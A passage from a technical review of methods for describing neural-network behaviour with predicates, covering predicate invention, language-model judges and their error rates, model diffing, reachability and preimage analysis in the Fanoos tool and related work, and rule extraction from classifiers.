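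A grammar generates candidate predicates by comparing one feature with a threshold and applying "not" and "for all". The program takes the 200 simplest candidates and repeatedly adds the one that most reduces an estimate of planning time, until none helps. In the block-stacking task, the planner's first plans stack blocks without picking them up. The program then adds a predicate equivalent to "holding this block", followed by "nothing is on top of this block" and "the hand is empty", and each addition rules out a class of impossible plans.

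The researchers compared the invented vocabulary with a hand-written one and with the goal predicates alone. The table gives the percentage of 50 new tasks that the planner solved within ten seconds, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Invented predicates | Hand-written predicates | Goal predicates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing blocks along a line | 98.6 | 98.4 | 39.6 |
| Stacking blocks | 98.4 | 98.6 | 3.2 |
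| Painting and storing objects | 100 | 99.6 | 0 |
| Assembling with tools | 96.8 | 100 | 0 |

In the first task, planning was also about 7.5 times faster than with the hand-written vocabulary. The program had invented a predicate that the engineers had not included. It means "this block is not on any target", and it keeps the planner from moving blocks that are already in place.

A predicate can be useful for one purpose and not for another. Silver and colleagues also tried choosing predicates by how well they predict the next symbolic state. In block stacking, the goal predicates and "holding this block" were enough for perfect prediction on the demonstrations. Adding "the hand is empty" could not improve that result, although the planner needs it. Neither criterion measures whether a person understands the predicates. The program labels the ones it invents P1, P2 and so on, and the researchers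 worked out their meanings afterwards. In *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025), readers have to infer the meaning of a predicate called P2_1 from its role. The action "Drop" requires it, and actions such as "Gaze" and "WalkOn" make it true or satisfy a companion requirement.

Pretrained models can name predicates from the start. In *From Pixels to Predicates*, Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025) give a vision-language model images from a few demonstrations and the names of the actions taken between them. The model proposes facts such as "no objects are on top of the table", and a program turns them into general predicates by replacing particular objects with variables. To evaluate a predicate on a new image, the program prompts the model to output "true", "false" or "unknown", and counts "unknown" as false.

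The model usually proposed over 100 predicates, too many to plan with. In a comparison that kept them all, the method failed completely. The full method then uses a search like the one Silver's team used to keep only the predicates that help planning. The search also favours whichever of two near-synonyms, such as "next to" and "touching", can be judged more reliably. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) also uses pretrained models to reduce the manual work of defining predicates.

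Athalye and colleagues tested their method on a Boston Dynamics Spot robot. It produced a correct plan in all 15 trials of a cleaning task and in 10 of 15 trials with a juice machine. A vision-language model that planned directly, without predicates, succeeded in 11 of the cleaning trials and 5 of the juice trials. Every failure of their method on the robot came from misjudging whether a predicate applied to an image during the test, so the vocabulary itself was adequate.

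### Sentences as predicates

Language models let us use almost any phrase as a predicate. In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat a phrase φ, such as "discusses the U.S. election", as a function ⟦φ⟧ that returns 1 if the phrase is true of a text x and 0 otherwise. They compute ⟦φ⟧(x) by prompting a language model with the phrase and the text.

Such predicates fall into the same classes as those in Fanoos. For a language model, a condition on the prompt is an input predicate and a condition on the response is an output predicate. One criterion in *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), that the response identifies an acacia as the respondent's favourite tree, is an output predicate because it depends only on the response. Another criterion is that the response explains "the asked scientific concept" in a friendly, rubber-duck-like manner. This is a joint predicate,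 since the judge needs the prompt to know which concept the user asked about.

Zhong's team used input predicates to compare two chatbots, Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Opus, which had similar overall ratings from users. People tended to prefer Llama's response when the prompt contained an open-ended or thought-provoking question, and Claude's when the prompt contained code or a technical question. The rating site's operators had reached a similar conclusion by hand.

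The program also finds the phrases. It first looks for a numerical direction that captures a pattern in the texts, then prompts a language model to describe what the texts at one end have in common. It keeps the candidates whose 0/1 values best match the direction, and keeps replacing the least useful phrase. On five collections of texts with known topics, the phrases reached an average F1 score of 0.64, against 0.27 for phrases that a language model produced directly from samples. (F1 combines the share of selected texts that belong to the topic with the share of the topic's texts selected, and 1 is perfect.)

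The individual scores show two problems. For the topic "athlete", the program found the phrase "sports", with an F1 of 0.98. The two words mean different things but select almost the same texts in that collection. They might not do so elsewhere, for instance on an article about a stadium. For the topic "film", the program found the right word but scored only 0.91, presumably because of how the judging model applied it. Zhong and colleagues add that evaluation is slow, because every phrase needs a model call for every text, and that some of the phrases are redundant.

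### Measuring the judge's errors

A judge's error rates limit what a sentence predicate can establish. Suppose a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of responses, and the judge misses it with probability b and reports it wrongly with probability a. The judge will then report it in a fraction

q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

With p = 1%, a = 2% and b = 10%, q is about 2.9%, so more than two thirds of the reported cases are false. Comparisons between models are safer. If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the difference in q equals the difference in p multiplied by 1 − a − b, so false reports shrink the difference but can't create one. That assumption fails if the judge is biased towards one model's style.

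Estimating a and b requires correct labels, which are expensive, so researchers often substitute a second judge. *Behavioral Couplings* had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 judge 4,800 stored responses again, so that any change in the results would come from the judge. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), two judges agreed on 58 of 60 effects of language on the style of a model's advice. This supports the overall pattern, but each effect averages over many responses, so the judges could still disagree on individual ones, and two models can make the same mistake. *VibeCheck* (2024), which looks for differences in style between models, measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, and compares its findings with differences that human annotators identified.

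*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) treats the judge as a noisy measuring device. One language model describes a possible difference between an original model and a modified one. Another, the judge, scores new responses from 0 to 100 by how well they fit the description, without knowing which model wrote them. The method keeps a description only if the scores differ significantly between the two models, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested. The paper reports the AUC, which is the probability that the scores put a random pair of responses, one from each model, in the right order. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

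As a test, Pope and colleagues instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas and checked whether the descriptions captured the change. In every run, at least one description matched the persona, as judged by another language model that agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. The average AUC was 0.94, but descriptions that did not match the persona still reached 0.90. These usually named a related but less specific trait, so a description can separate two models very well without correctly identifying what changed. Real modifications were harder to detect. On one set of prompts, Pope and colleagues confirmed 108 of 135 descriptions for a model retrained on reasoning examples (average AUC 0.74) and 41 of 135 for a model with edited facts (AUC 0.63).

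A conventional program can sometimes check the judge. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For each prompt, the judge decided whether a described behaviour was stronger in one model's response, stronger in the other's, or absent from both. One description was that the newer version uses more tables, and the judge found this on 11.4% of prompts. A direct count showed that the share of responses with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, an increase of 13.2 percentage points, which is close to the judge's figure. Most interesting descriptions can't be checked this simply.

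Kempf and colleagues also studied a model fine-tuned to assume its user was female. Neither of the two methods they compared found this assumption, because it rarely affected the responses to their prompts. Both methods instead reported real side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed responses. Nothing in the results showed that a description was missing, because the methods are scored only on the descriptions they find. By contrast, the search for a missing precondition starts from a particular failure, so an empty list of candidates shows that the vocabulary can't explain it.

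## How can one find where in a network's behaviour a predicate holds?

Reachability analysis can prove claims that no list of test runs can, such as "Whenever the car is close and fast, it brakes hard", which covers infinitely many inputs. Given a set of inputs, it computes a set that is certain to contain every output the network can give on them. Fanoos uses the simplest kind of set, a box, which has one interval for each variable.

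### Pushing a box through a layer

Suppose each input xᵢ of a unit lies between aᵢ and bᵢ. The unit's weighted sum is smallest when the inputs with positive weights are at their lower limits and those with negative weights are at their upper limits. For the largest sum, the limits swap:

- least sum = β + (wᵢaᵢ added up over positive weights) + (wᵢbᵢ added up over negative weights)
- greatest sum = β + (wᵢbᵢ added up over positive weights) + (wᵢaᵢ added up over negative weights)

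An activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, preserves order, so applying it to the two sums gives the unit's least and greatest activation. The intervals for all the units in a layer form a new box, which is the input to the next layer. Bayani and Mitsch show by induction that the last box contains every output the network can produce from inputs in the first.

For the braking network, take distances from 0 to 0.5 and speeds from 0.5 to 1.

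| Quantity | Least | Greatest |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ − x₁ | 0 | 1 |
| h₁ | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.5 |
| y = h₁ + h₂ | 0 | 1.5 |

The braking force on this box actually ranges from 0 to 1. The ranges for h₁ and h₂ are exact, so the error comes from adding them. h₁ reaches 1 only at distance 0 and h₂ reaches 0.5 only at distance 0.5, so no input produces both. The result is an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible value and some impossible ones.

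Refinement reduces the error by splitting the box. If we cut the distance at 0.25, the left half gives braking between 0.25 and 1.25 and the right half gives 0 to 1.25, so the upper bound falls from 1.5 to 1.25. The box for "close and fast" (distance up to 0.25, speed from 0.75) gives 0.5 to 1.25. The upper end is still too high, but the lower end is enough to prove that a car that is close and fast always brakes hard.

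"Whenever the car is fast, it brakes hard" is also true, but boxes cannot prove it. In a box with speeds from 0.75 upwards and distances from a to b, where a and b lie between 0.25 and 0.75, the least value of h₁ is 0.75 − b and the least value of h₂ is a − 0.25. These add up to 0.5 − (b − a), so the computed bound falls short of 0.5 by exactly the width of the box. A hundred vertical slices prove that a fast car brakes with force at least 0.49, which would be enough for most engineers but fails a check for y ≥ 0.5. Fanoos's boxes therefore could not confirm "Brake hard" as a reply to "What do you do when fast?", even though it is correct.

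### Losing the link between input and output

Joint predicates are harder to handle. At distance 0 the braking force equals the speed, so y ≤ x₂ holds with equality. For a small box there, with distances from 0 to 0.01 and speeds from 0.5 to 0.51, the computed range of the braking force is 0.49 to 0.51, which is exact. But a pair of boxes shows only that the speed lies in one interval and the braking force in the other. The pair therefore includes speed 0.5 with braking force 0.51, which violates the predicate. Smaller boxes make the violation smaller, but it remains in every box that includes distance 0 and more than one speed.

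Carrying a formula in terms of the inputs through the network along with the intervals solves this problem. On the tiny box, h₁ is always on and h₂ is always off, so y = x₂ − x₁. The distance x₁ is never negative, so y ≤ x₂.

A unit that is on for part of a box and off for the rest has no single linear formula over the box, but straight lines can bound its output from above and below. If its weighted sum z runs from l (below zero) to u (above zero), then ReLU(z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l). *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) builds on bounds of this kind. On the first box above, the line for h₂ gives y ≤ 1.5x₂ − 0.5x₁ − 0.25, which is never more than 1.25. This is the same bound we get by cutting the box in two, but it doesn't require the cut.

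The lines also show where to cut. On one side of the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 1, h₂ is off and y = x₂ − x₁, while on the other side h₂ is on and y = 2x₂ − 1. Neither formula exceeds x₂, so one cut along the diagonal proves y ≤ x₂ on that whole box. Vertical and horizontal cuts never complete the proof, because the box containing the corner at distance 0 and speed 1 always contains part of the diagonal.

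*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) starts from a very similar example, a two-unit network that computes the larger of two numbers. Hjort and Rezine then tested slanted cuts on ACAS Xu, a standard set of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units and five outputs. In one case, an established tool that cuts parallel to the axes needed 621,592 pieces to complete a proof, while slanted cuts needed 17,532. For networks of this size, slanted cuts led to fewer pieces in about 94% of cases but saved time in only about 12%, because each cut requires solving several small optimisation problems.

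### The refinement loop in Fanoos

Fanoos uses plain boxes and cuts parallel to the axes. It adapts counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a technique from software verification that starts with a coarse description of a system and refines it only where the answer is in doubt. Given a question whose content is the formula φ, Fanoos first halves the input space along every axis, which gives 2⁷ = 128 boxes for the pendulum controller. It then treats each box as follows:

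1. Push the box through the network to get an output box.
2. Ask a solver whether φ is false at every point of the combined input and output box. If so, discard the box.
3. If the box has reached the stopping size, keep it. The stopping size is a limit on the longest side, measured as a fraction of the whole input range on that axis.
4. Ask the solver whether φ is true at every point of the combined box. If so, cut the box down to the stopping size and keep all the pieces without further checks.
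5. Otherwise, split the box along its longest side and return to step 1 with each piece. Fanoos picks two pieces with probability 0.8 and three with probability 0.2.

Measuring sides as fractions lets Fanoos compare axes with different units, such as metres and radians. Before each call to the solver, it tries some random points, because a single point where φ is true means the box can't be discarded. The solver's task is fairly easy because its formulas describe only φ and the sides of a box, and the network's weights matter only in step 1.

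Suppose the question is "When do you brake hard?" and Fanoos always cuts boxes in half. The car really brakes hard on 31.25% of the input space.

| Stopping size | Boxes kept | Share of input space kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 62.5% |
| 0.125 | 30 | 46.9% |
| 0.0625 | 100 | 39.1% |

Each time the stopping size halves, the surplus also halves and the number of boxes roughly triples. The number of boxes rises steeply with more inputs. Halving every side of a seven-dimensional box produces 128 smaller ones, and a full grid at stopping size 0.125 on the pendulum controller would have 8⁷, or about 2.1 million, boxes. Discarding boxes early matters because, by rejecting one of the first 128, Fanoos avoids examining the 16,384 boxes of the final size inside it.

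### What soundness covers

The loop is sound, meaning it never omits a case that can occur, but the boxes it keeps can include extra cases. For example, at stopping size 0.25, Fanoos keeps the box with distances from 0.25 to 0.5 and speeds from 0.5 to 0.75, but the car brakes hard there only when its speed is exactly 0.75.

A kept box may contain no case where the predicate is true. Suppose someone asks when the car brakes with force 1.2 or more, which never happens. At stopping size 0.25, the computed range for "close and fast" still reaches 1.25, so Fanoos would describe situations in which the car supposedly brakes that hard. At 0.125, no computed range exceeds 1.125, and Fanoos would correctly find nothing. An empty answer therefore proves that something cannot happen. After a non-empty answer, an engineer still has to find an input that triggers the behaviour to show that it can happen.

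The guarantee is also limited to the network's output. In Bayani and Mitsch's example, a car's controller attempts a hard stop on an icy road. Fanoos can establish that the controller signals the stop, but the car may do something else. The analysis covers a single pass through the network and doesn't track where the resulting action leads.

### Sampling instead of proof

For "usually" questions, Fanoos replaces the solver in step 2 with repeated random sampling and skips step 4. It samples uniformly from the boxes where the content might be true, so "usually" does not reflect how often a situation arises in operation. A well-trained pendulum controller presumably spends most of its time near upright, but a sample is just as likely to land on a steep lean within the box. Bayani and Mitsch argue that uniform sampling explores more of the system's behaviour and supports what-if questions, and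 add that users could supply an estimate of the typical distribution instead. Björklund and colleagues' tool similarly lets users weight inputs by likelihood or importance, but they warn that if most of the weight falls on a small area, reliable estimates need very many samples.

Random sampling can miss the region where a predicate holds. If the predicate holds in a fraction f of a box, n random points all miss that region with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. When f is 1%, 100 points all miss it 37% of the time, and 1,000 points almost never do.

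The same arithmetic can produce a guarantee. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, keep a box only if the condition is true at every sampled point, whereas Fanoos requires only one such point. If the condition holds in less than a fraction R of the box's volume, the probability that n random points all satisfy it is below Rⁿ. This probability is at most δ when n is at least ln δ / ln R. For R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, that means 1,379 points. If the condition is true at all of them, it holds in at least 99.5% of the box's volume, with 99.9% confidence. This is much closer to the everyday meaning of "usually" than the rule in Fanoos.

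However, the confidence applies to each box separately, so among 1,024 candidate boxes, about one bad box could pass on average. Covering all the boxes at once with the same confidence would take roughly twice as many samples per box, which is still little computation.

### Working back from the output

The complete answer to "When do you brake hard?" is the set of all inputs on which the car brakes hard. This set is called the preimage in mathematics and the weakest precondition in program verification, meaning the least restrictive condition on the input that ensures the required output. Fanoos finds it indirectly, by passing boxes of inputs forwards through the network and checking the resulting outputs. Other methods work backwards from the output or compute the preimage exactly.

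The braking network is simple enough to do by hand. The lines x₂ = x₁ and x₁ + x₂ = 1 divide the input square into four regions, and y has a single linear formula in each. Solving y ≥ 0.5 region by region shows that the car brakes hard exactly when one of these holds:

- the speed is at least 0.75
- the speed exceeds the distance by at least 0.5
- the speed and the distance add up to at least 1.5

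This answer is complete and includes nothing extra. The second and third conditions have slanted edges, so boxes can only approximate them.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, automate this for any network built from piecewise-linear parts, including ReLU layers. They restrict the input to a two-dimensional slice, divide the slice into regions where the network is linear, and solve for where the condition holds in each region. On an ACAS Xu network, this took seconds and produced an exact map of the advice for every position of an intruding aircraft. The map showed that when the intruder is in a band behind and to the left of the plane, the network advises a weak left turn, towards the intruder. An earlier method that over-approximates the network was too imprecise to produce useful maps. The exact method holds three of the five inputs fixed in each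 map, so a map misses any fault that appears only at other values of those three.

Keeping all the inputs is harder because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially. Dathathri, Gao and Murray (2019), in *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation*, therefore use interpolants to find a simpler set that encloses the preimage. Given two formulas A and B that cannot both be true, an interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B, and uses only variables that occur in both.

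The method starts at the last layer. A describes the activations that lead to the desired output, and B lists activations recorded from sample inputs that led to a different output. The interpolant is a simple condition that holds for all the activations A describes and for none of those B lists. This condition becomes the target for the previous layer, and the process repeats until it reaches the inputs. Because each interpolant includes everything that A allows, the final condition includes every input that leads to the desired output.

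On a cart-pole controller with four inputs and two hidden layers, each computation took under five minutes. The enclosing set for each action, left or right, was a union of just two half-spaces (a half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary). A controller built from these conditions balanced the pole with a perfect score. The conditions are much simpler than the network, though cart-pole is an easy task. In a separate test on a toy classification problem, using networks with two to four hidden layers and 5 to 20 units per layer, run time grew almost linearly with depth but exponentially with width, so the method suits narrow networks.

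### Grouping states by their predicates

All the methods so far examine one decision at a time, but a controller acts repeatedly, and an engineer may want to know whether a series of decisions can end in a crash. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2021), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, address this question by grouping together all the states in which the same predicates are true. With the predicates "close" and "fast", there are four groups: close and fast, close but not fast, fast but not close, and neither.

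The method draws an arrow from one group to another if the network's chosen action in at least one state of the first group leads to a state in the second. If no path of arrows leads from a starting group to a group containing unsafe states, the controller is safe. A path to an unsafe group doesn't prove the controller is unsafe, because there may be no single run that follows the whole path. For example, one state in "fast but not close" may lead to a state in "close but not fast", while a different state in "close but not fast" leads to a crash.

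For every arrow, a solver must decide whether a suitable state exists, and here the formula has to include the whole network. Vinzent and Hoffmann reduce the work by first running tests that need less computation. One ignores the network and checks whether the action could lead from the first group to the second. Another checks whether the network ever chooses that action in the first group. If it never does, many arrows are ruled out at once. A third lets whole-number variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easier and can add solutions but not remove any.

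This reverses the order used in Fanoos, which finds boxes first and then looks for words to describe them. Here each group comes with its description, and a predicate such as x ≤ y can define a slanted boundary. But the number of groups can double with each new predicate. The 62 input predicates in the pendulum vocabulary allow 2⁶², or about 4.6 × 10¹⁸, combinations, although most are contradictory. Using a small set of predicates avoids this growth but may group together states for which the network behaves very differently.

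Vinzent and Hoffmann assume that someone supplies the predicates, and note that good ones should separate regions where the network behaves differently. They tested the method on Racetrack, a simple grid-based driving game, with deterministic moves. They conclude only that verifying such controllers may be more feasible than it first appears, which is fair for a study of one game.

### How large a network can these methods handle?

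Computing a preimage exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes that the usual response is to compute approximate or probabilistic preimages instead. The paper uses such an approximation during training to locate the regions where a safety certificate still fails.

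Marzari and colleagues compared the methods on two aerospace tasks. The exact method and PREMAP, an earlier version of the Björklund group's tool, return only regions proved correct. Marzari's method, RF-ProVe, trains many small decision trees on 20,000 sampled inputs and takes the boxes where every sample satisfied the condition. It then tests each box with fresh samples, as described above.

| Task | Method | Regions | Share of preimage found | Wrongly included | Time |
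|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| Collision avoidance | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| Collision avoidance | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

Stopping at 90% of the preimage saved far more time than giving up proof did. On the harder task, the sampled answer also has about a seventh as many regions, which makes it easier to read. Fresh samples cut the incorrect share of the volume that RF-ProVe returned on that task from 3.4% to 0.3%.

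Björklund and colleagues improved the proof-based approach in PREMAP2, which splits the problem by the state of individual units. It can compute an inner set, where the condition certainly holds, and an outer set, outside which it certainly doesn't. It proved 75% of the inner set for a lunar-lander controller in 30 seconds and for a cart-pole controller in 21 seconds, but reached only 46.5% on Dubins rejoin within the ten-minute limit. Outer sets were much easier, taking at most about three seconds for each of the five controllers tested. Fanoos offers this easier, outer-set kind of guarantee.

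On Dubins rejoin, Björklund and colleagues report that the original PREMAP found 0% of the inner set, while Marzari and colleagues report that it found 78.7%. The two groups used different input ranges, and Björklund's group made PREMAP cut on units, even though they acknowledge that cutting the inputs may suit the task better. Their large improvement over PREMAP on this task therefore gives an engineer little basis for choosing between the tools.

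For image networks, the analysis covers only a small part of the input. Björklund's group used 32 × 32-pixel colour pictures of traffic signs and let a patch of between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 pixels take any values while the rest stayed fixed. Even the largest patch frees only 108 of the picture's 3,072 numbers. PREMAP2 reached its target of 90% of the inner set within ten minutes for 85% of patches on a fully connected network and 70% on a convolutional one with 28,800 units in its first layer. The original PREMAP reached it for 50% and 36%. These results can show that a sticker in one corner won't change how the network classifies one particular photograph, but they fall far short of finding every picture that the network classifies as a stop sign.

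Another approach is to replace the network with a model whose preimages don't need to be approximated. *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* (2026) presents one such type of model, TRIO, whose preimages are always finite unions of ellipsoid-shaped regions. The paper proves that TRIO can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. But its guaranteed error shrinks only as Q^(−1/d), where Q is the number of components and d the number of inputs. With seven inputs, halving the guaranteed error takes 128 times as many components. Halving every side of the boxes in Fanoos multiplies their number by the same factor. TRIO's exact preimages also describe only TRIO itself, so they don't help an engineer who needs to explain a controller that is already trained.

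## How are predicates chosen and combined into an explanation?

Fanoos's search for where a predicate holds produces a list of boxes. For the pendulum controller, a box that covers both inputs and outputs has nine pairs of limits, and an answer can involve hundreds of boxes. Fanoos turns this list into a short set of alternatives joined by "or", one per line. Each alternative is one predicate or several joined by "and".

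### From boxes to words

Boxes that fit together exactly may first merge into larger ones. Fanoos then works through these steps:

1. For each box, it keeps the predicates that are true at every point of the box. Random points eliminate most of the others, and a solver checks what remains.
2. It prefers the predicates that stop being true soonest outside the box. To find them, it samples points in a series of ever larger frames around the box, by default up to 2.6 times the box's size. For each variable, it keeps the predicate that fails first.
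3. If no predicate is true throughout the box, or none fails within those frames, it creates a box-range predicate. After a request for more abstraction, it may accept the loose predicates instead.
4. It repeatedly picks the predicate that describes a not yet described variable in the largest number of boxes. Predicates picked for the same box form an "and".
5. It repeats this selection using only the terms from step 4. This time a term counts for every box in which it is true, even if a tighter predicate exists there.
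6. It removes any term whose boxes the other terms cover between them. It tries to remove box-range predicates first, then "and" terms, then single predicates.

Steps 4 and 5 are greedy, meaning they pick the best next option without looking ahead. Finding the smallest set of predicates that covers all the boxes is NP-hard, so a greedy method is a reasonable compromise. Bayani and Mitsch include step 3 so that a vague predicate chosen for one awkward box doesn't replace more precise ones elsewhere.

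The paper's prose and pseudocode differ on some details, and Bayani and Mitsch advise readers to trust the pseudocode. For example, if one box is "close" and another is "close and fast", a formula in the main text keeps only the longer term and leaves the slower cases undescribed, while the pseudocode doesn't have this fault.

### Three boxes and four predicates

Suppose a user asks the braking network "When do you brake hard?" with a stopping size of 0.25. Fanoos keeps ten boxes, which can merge into three. The vocabulary has the words "close" (distance at most 0.25), "far" (distance at least 0.75), "fast" (speed at least 0.75) and "visible" (distance at most 0.8).

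| Box | Distance | Speed | Share of volume | True throughout | Fails soonest outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 1 | 30% | close, visible | close |
| Middle | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 1 | 40% | visible | visible |
| Distant | 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 to 1 | 30% | far | far |

Fanoos removes "fast" in step 1 because every box includes speeds below 0.75. In the near box, "close" fails as soon as the box grows, while "visible" would fail only after the box had grown more than fivefold. In step 4, Fanoos therefore picks "close", "visible" and "far", one for each box. In step 5, it picks "visible" first because that predicate covers both the near and the middle box. It then leaves out "close", which would cover no additional box. The answer has two lines, "visible" and "far".

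With each line, Fanoos prints the share of the boxes' volume that only that line covers and the share that it covers in total. Here both shares are 0.7 for "visible" and 0.3 for "far", since no box satisfies both predicates throughout. Fanoos orders the lines by the first share and breaks ties with the second.

Despite these high scores, the answer rules out no inputs, because every possible input is visible or far. Removing "far" from the vocabulary would improve the answer. Fanoos would then describe the distant box by its ranges, and the user would at least learn that the car never brakes hard at distances above 0.8 and speeds below 0.25.

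### What the scores leave out

The scores measure how much of the behaviour being asked about a line covers, which Bayani and Mitsch compare to recall, but not how much else the line covers. For example, "fast" covers 80% of the region where the car brakes hard, and nothing outside it. "Speed at least 0.5" covers the whole region, but the car brakes hard on only 62.5% of the inputs it covers. Ranking by coverage puts "speed at least 0.5" first, even though "fast" is more precise.

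Calculating the missing figure would require the volume of each predicate over the whole input space, and a predicate can be an arbitrary formula. Bayani and Mitsch consider this non-trivial but suggest that a program could do much of the work once, in advance. Random sampling would also give a good estimate in most cases, and it would have revealed the problem with "visible" immediately.

The specificity test in step 2 only partly fills the gap. It compares predicates near one box, so it can choose "close" over "visible" there, but it does not measure how far either predicate extends elsewhere. Step 5 can then reverse the choice, as it did in the example.

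### Reading the pendulum session

Bayani and Mitsch print a session in which a user puts two questions to the pendulum controller. The opening question is when the controller usually gives a low torque and a high state-value estimate. The reply has six lines, each with a single predicate:

- the cart's position is near normal
- the upper segment's rotation rate is near normal
- the lower segment's rotation rate is high
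- the upper segment's angle is low
- the cart's velocity is low
- the lower segment's angle is low

These six conditions are alternatives, so they need not all hold at once. The line about the cart's position has a total score of 0.61, which means the cart is near its normal position throughout boxes that make up 61% of the volume. This does little to explain why the torque is low.

When the user asks for less abstraction, they get 18 lines. The session shows five of these, each joining five or six predicates. Three of the five include a low angle and a high rotation rate for the lower segment. The vocabulary has separate words for magnitudes, which suggests that plain "low" and "high" refer to signed values. If so, the segment leans to one side and is swinging back towards upright, so a high value estimate makes sense. A "low" torque might then be a strong push in the negative direction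 rather than a gentle one. The user would have to look up the definitions to be sure.

The other question asks for the circumstances in which the lower segment rotates slowly and the torque is large in either direction. Fanoos finds 32 descriptions, and the user stops after five. When the user asks for more abstraction, Fanoos reduces the answer to three descriptions.

| Answer | Line in plain words | Unique score | Total score |
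|---|---|---|---|
| 32 lines | The upper segment rotates fast | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| 32 lines | Both segments lean left and the upper one rotates slowly | 0.101 | 0.178 |
| 32 lines | Both lean left and the upper one turns counterclockwise | 0.099 | 0.163 |
| 32 lines | Both lean right and the upper one turns clockwise | 0.079 | 0.145 |
| 32 lines | The lower one is "down", the upper one is to the right, and the state value is very low | 0.067 | 0.128 |
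| 3 lines | The upper segment is not near its target position | 0.444 | 0.486 |
| 3 lines | The upper segment rotates fast | 0.336 | 0.366 |
| 3 lines | The upper segment is to the right and the state value is very low | 0.220 | 0.237 |

The line about fast rotation shows that the controller can apply large torques when the upper segment moves fast, even if the lower one is nearly still. The next line shows that it may also apply them when both segments lean left and the upper one moves slowly. The two lines after that are mirror images. Both seem to describe an upper segment that is falling further to the side on which it already leans, which is when one would hope a balancing controller pushes hard.

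The line with "down" is harder to interpret. Across the whole input space, the lower segment leans at most 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), so "down" can't mean that the segment hangs down. The very low state value means the network predicts little future reward, which fits a pole that is about to fall.

The three-line answer allows a firmer conclusion because its lines together cover every box. Suppose the upper segment is near its target position and isn't rotating fast. Then, within the limits of the input space, the controller never combines a large torque with a slowly rotating lower segment, unless the upper segment is to the right and the state value is very low. Someone who has read only five of the 32 lines can't draw such a conclusion, because the other 27 may describe further cases.

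The short answer could also mislead. Its last line mentions only the right, but the controller may still treat left and right alike, because the matching cases on the left may fall under one of the other two lines. "Not near its target position" may apply to many situations in which the torque is small, and neither score would measure this. The answer may also be shorter without being more abstract.

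The scores also depend on the boxes. "The upper segment rotates fast" has a total score of 0.188 in one answer and 0.366 in the other, although the question, the words and the controller are the same. The scores probably differ because Fanoos changed the boxes after the user's request.

The printed unique scores also don't match their definition in the pseudocode. In the three-line answer, they add up to exactly 1, but the total scores add up to 1.09, so the lines must overlap. Under that definition, a unique score includes only the volume that one line alone covers, so the unique scores should add up to less than 1. The program may have rescaled them or split the volume of shared boxes between lines. Readers can still use them to rank the lines but shouldn't take them as exact shares.

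### Fitting rules to samples instead

The usual alternative is to collect input-output pairs from the network and search for rules that reproduce them, as TREPAN did with decision trees in the 1990s. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) is a current example. Its method needs no vocabulary beyond the names of the inputs, because the search sets the thresholds.

A rule has the form "if these conditions hold, then this class". Each condition compares an input variable with a number or another variable, and can include coefficients and powers. Every rule also has a weight. To classify an example, the program adds up the weights of the rules that apply for each class and returns the class with the largest sum. A default rule covers examples to which no other rule applies.

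An evolutionary algorithm recombines and alters a population of 100 rule sets over 200 generations, favouring those with the highest fidelity to the network. A second version also minimises the number of conditions. It keeps a range of compromises between the two goals, choosing rule sets that no other rule set beats on both.

Kodavanti and colleagues tested the method on networks with two small hidden layers, trained on data about breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. They trained each network on patients whose measurements all lay in the middle of the distribution and held back those with extreme values. For networks trained on the middle 80% of the data, minimising the rule sets reduced the average number of conditions from 38.6 to 1.5 for breast cancer, from 132.4 to 7.0 for heart disease and from 102.9 to 5.8 for diabetes. Across all splits, the minimised rule sets had between 1.5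 and 13.9 conditions on average.

Fidelity guides the search, but the paper reports accuracy on the patients' true diagnoses instead. Accuracy still limits fidelity because, with two classes, the rules and the network disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If the network's accuracy is a and the rules' accuracy is r, fidelity must lie between a + r − 1 and 1 − |a − r|. The table applies these bounds to the concise rule sets for the 80% split.

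| Data | Network accuracy | Rule-set accuracy | Possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, middle | 100% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Breast cancer, tails | 75.9% | 92.5% | 68.4% to 83.4% |
| Heart disease, middle | 88.8% | 89.3% | 78.1% to 99.5% |
| Heart disease, tails | 77.7% | 84.8% | 62.5% to 92.9% |
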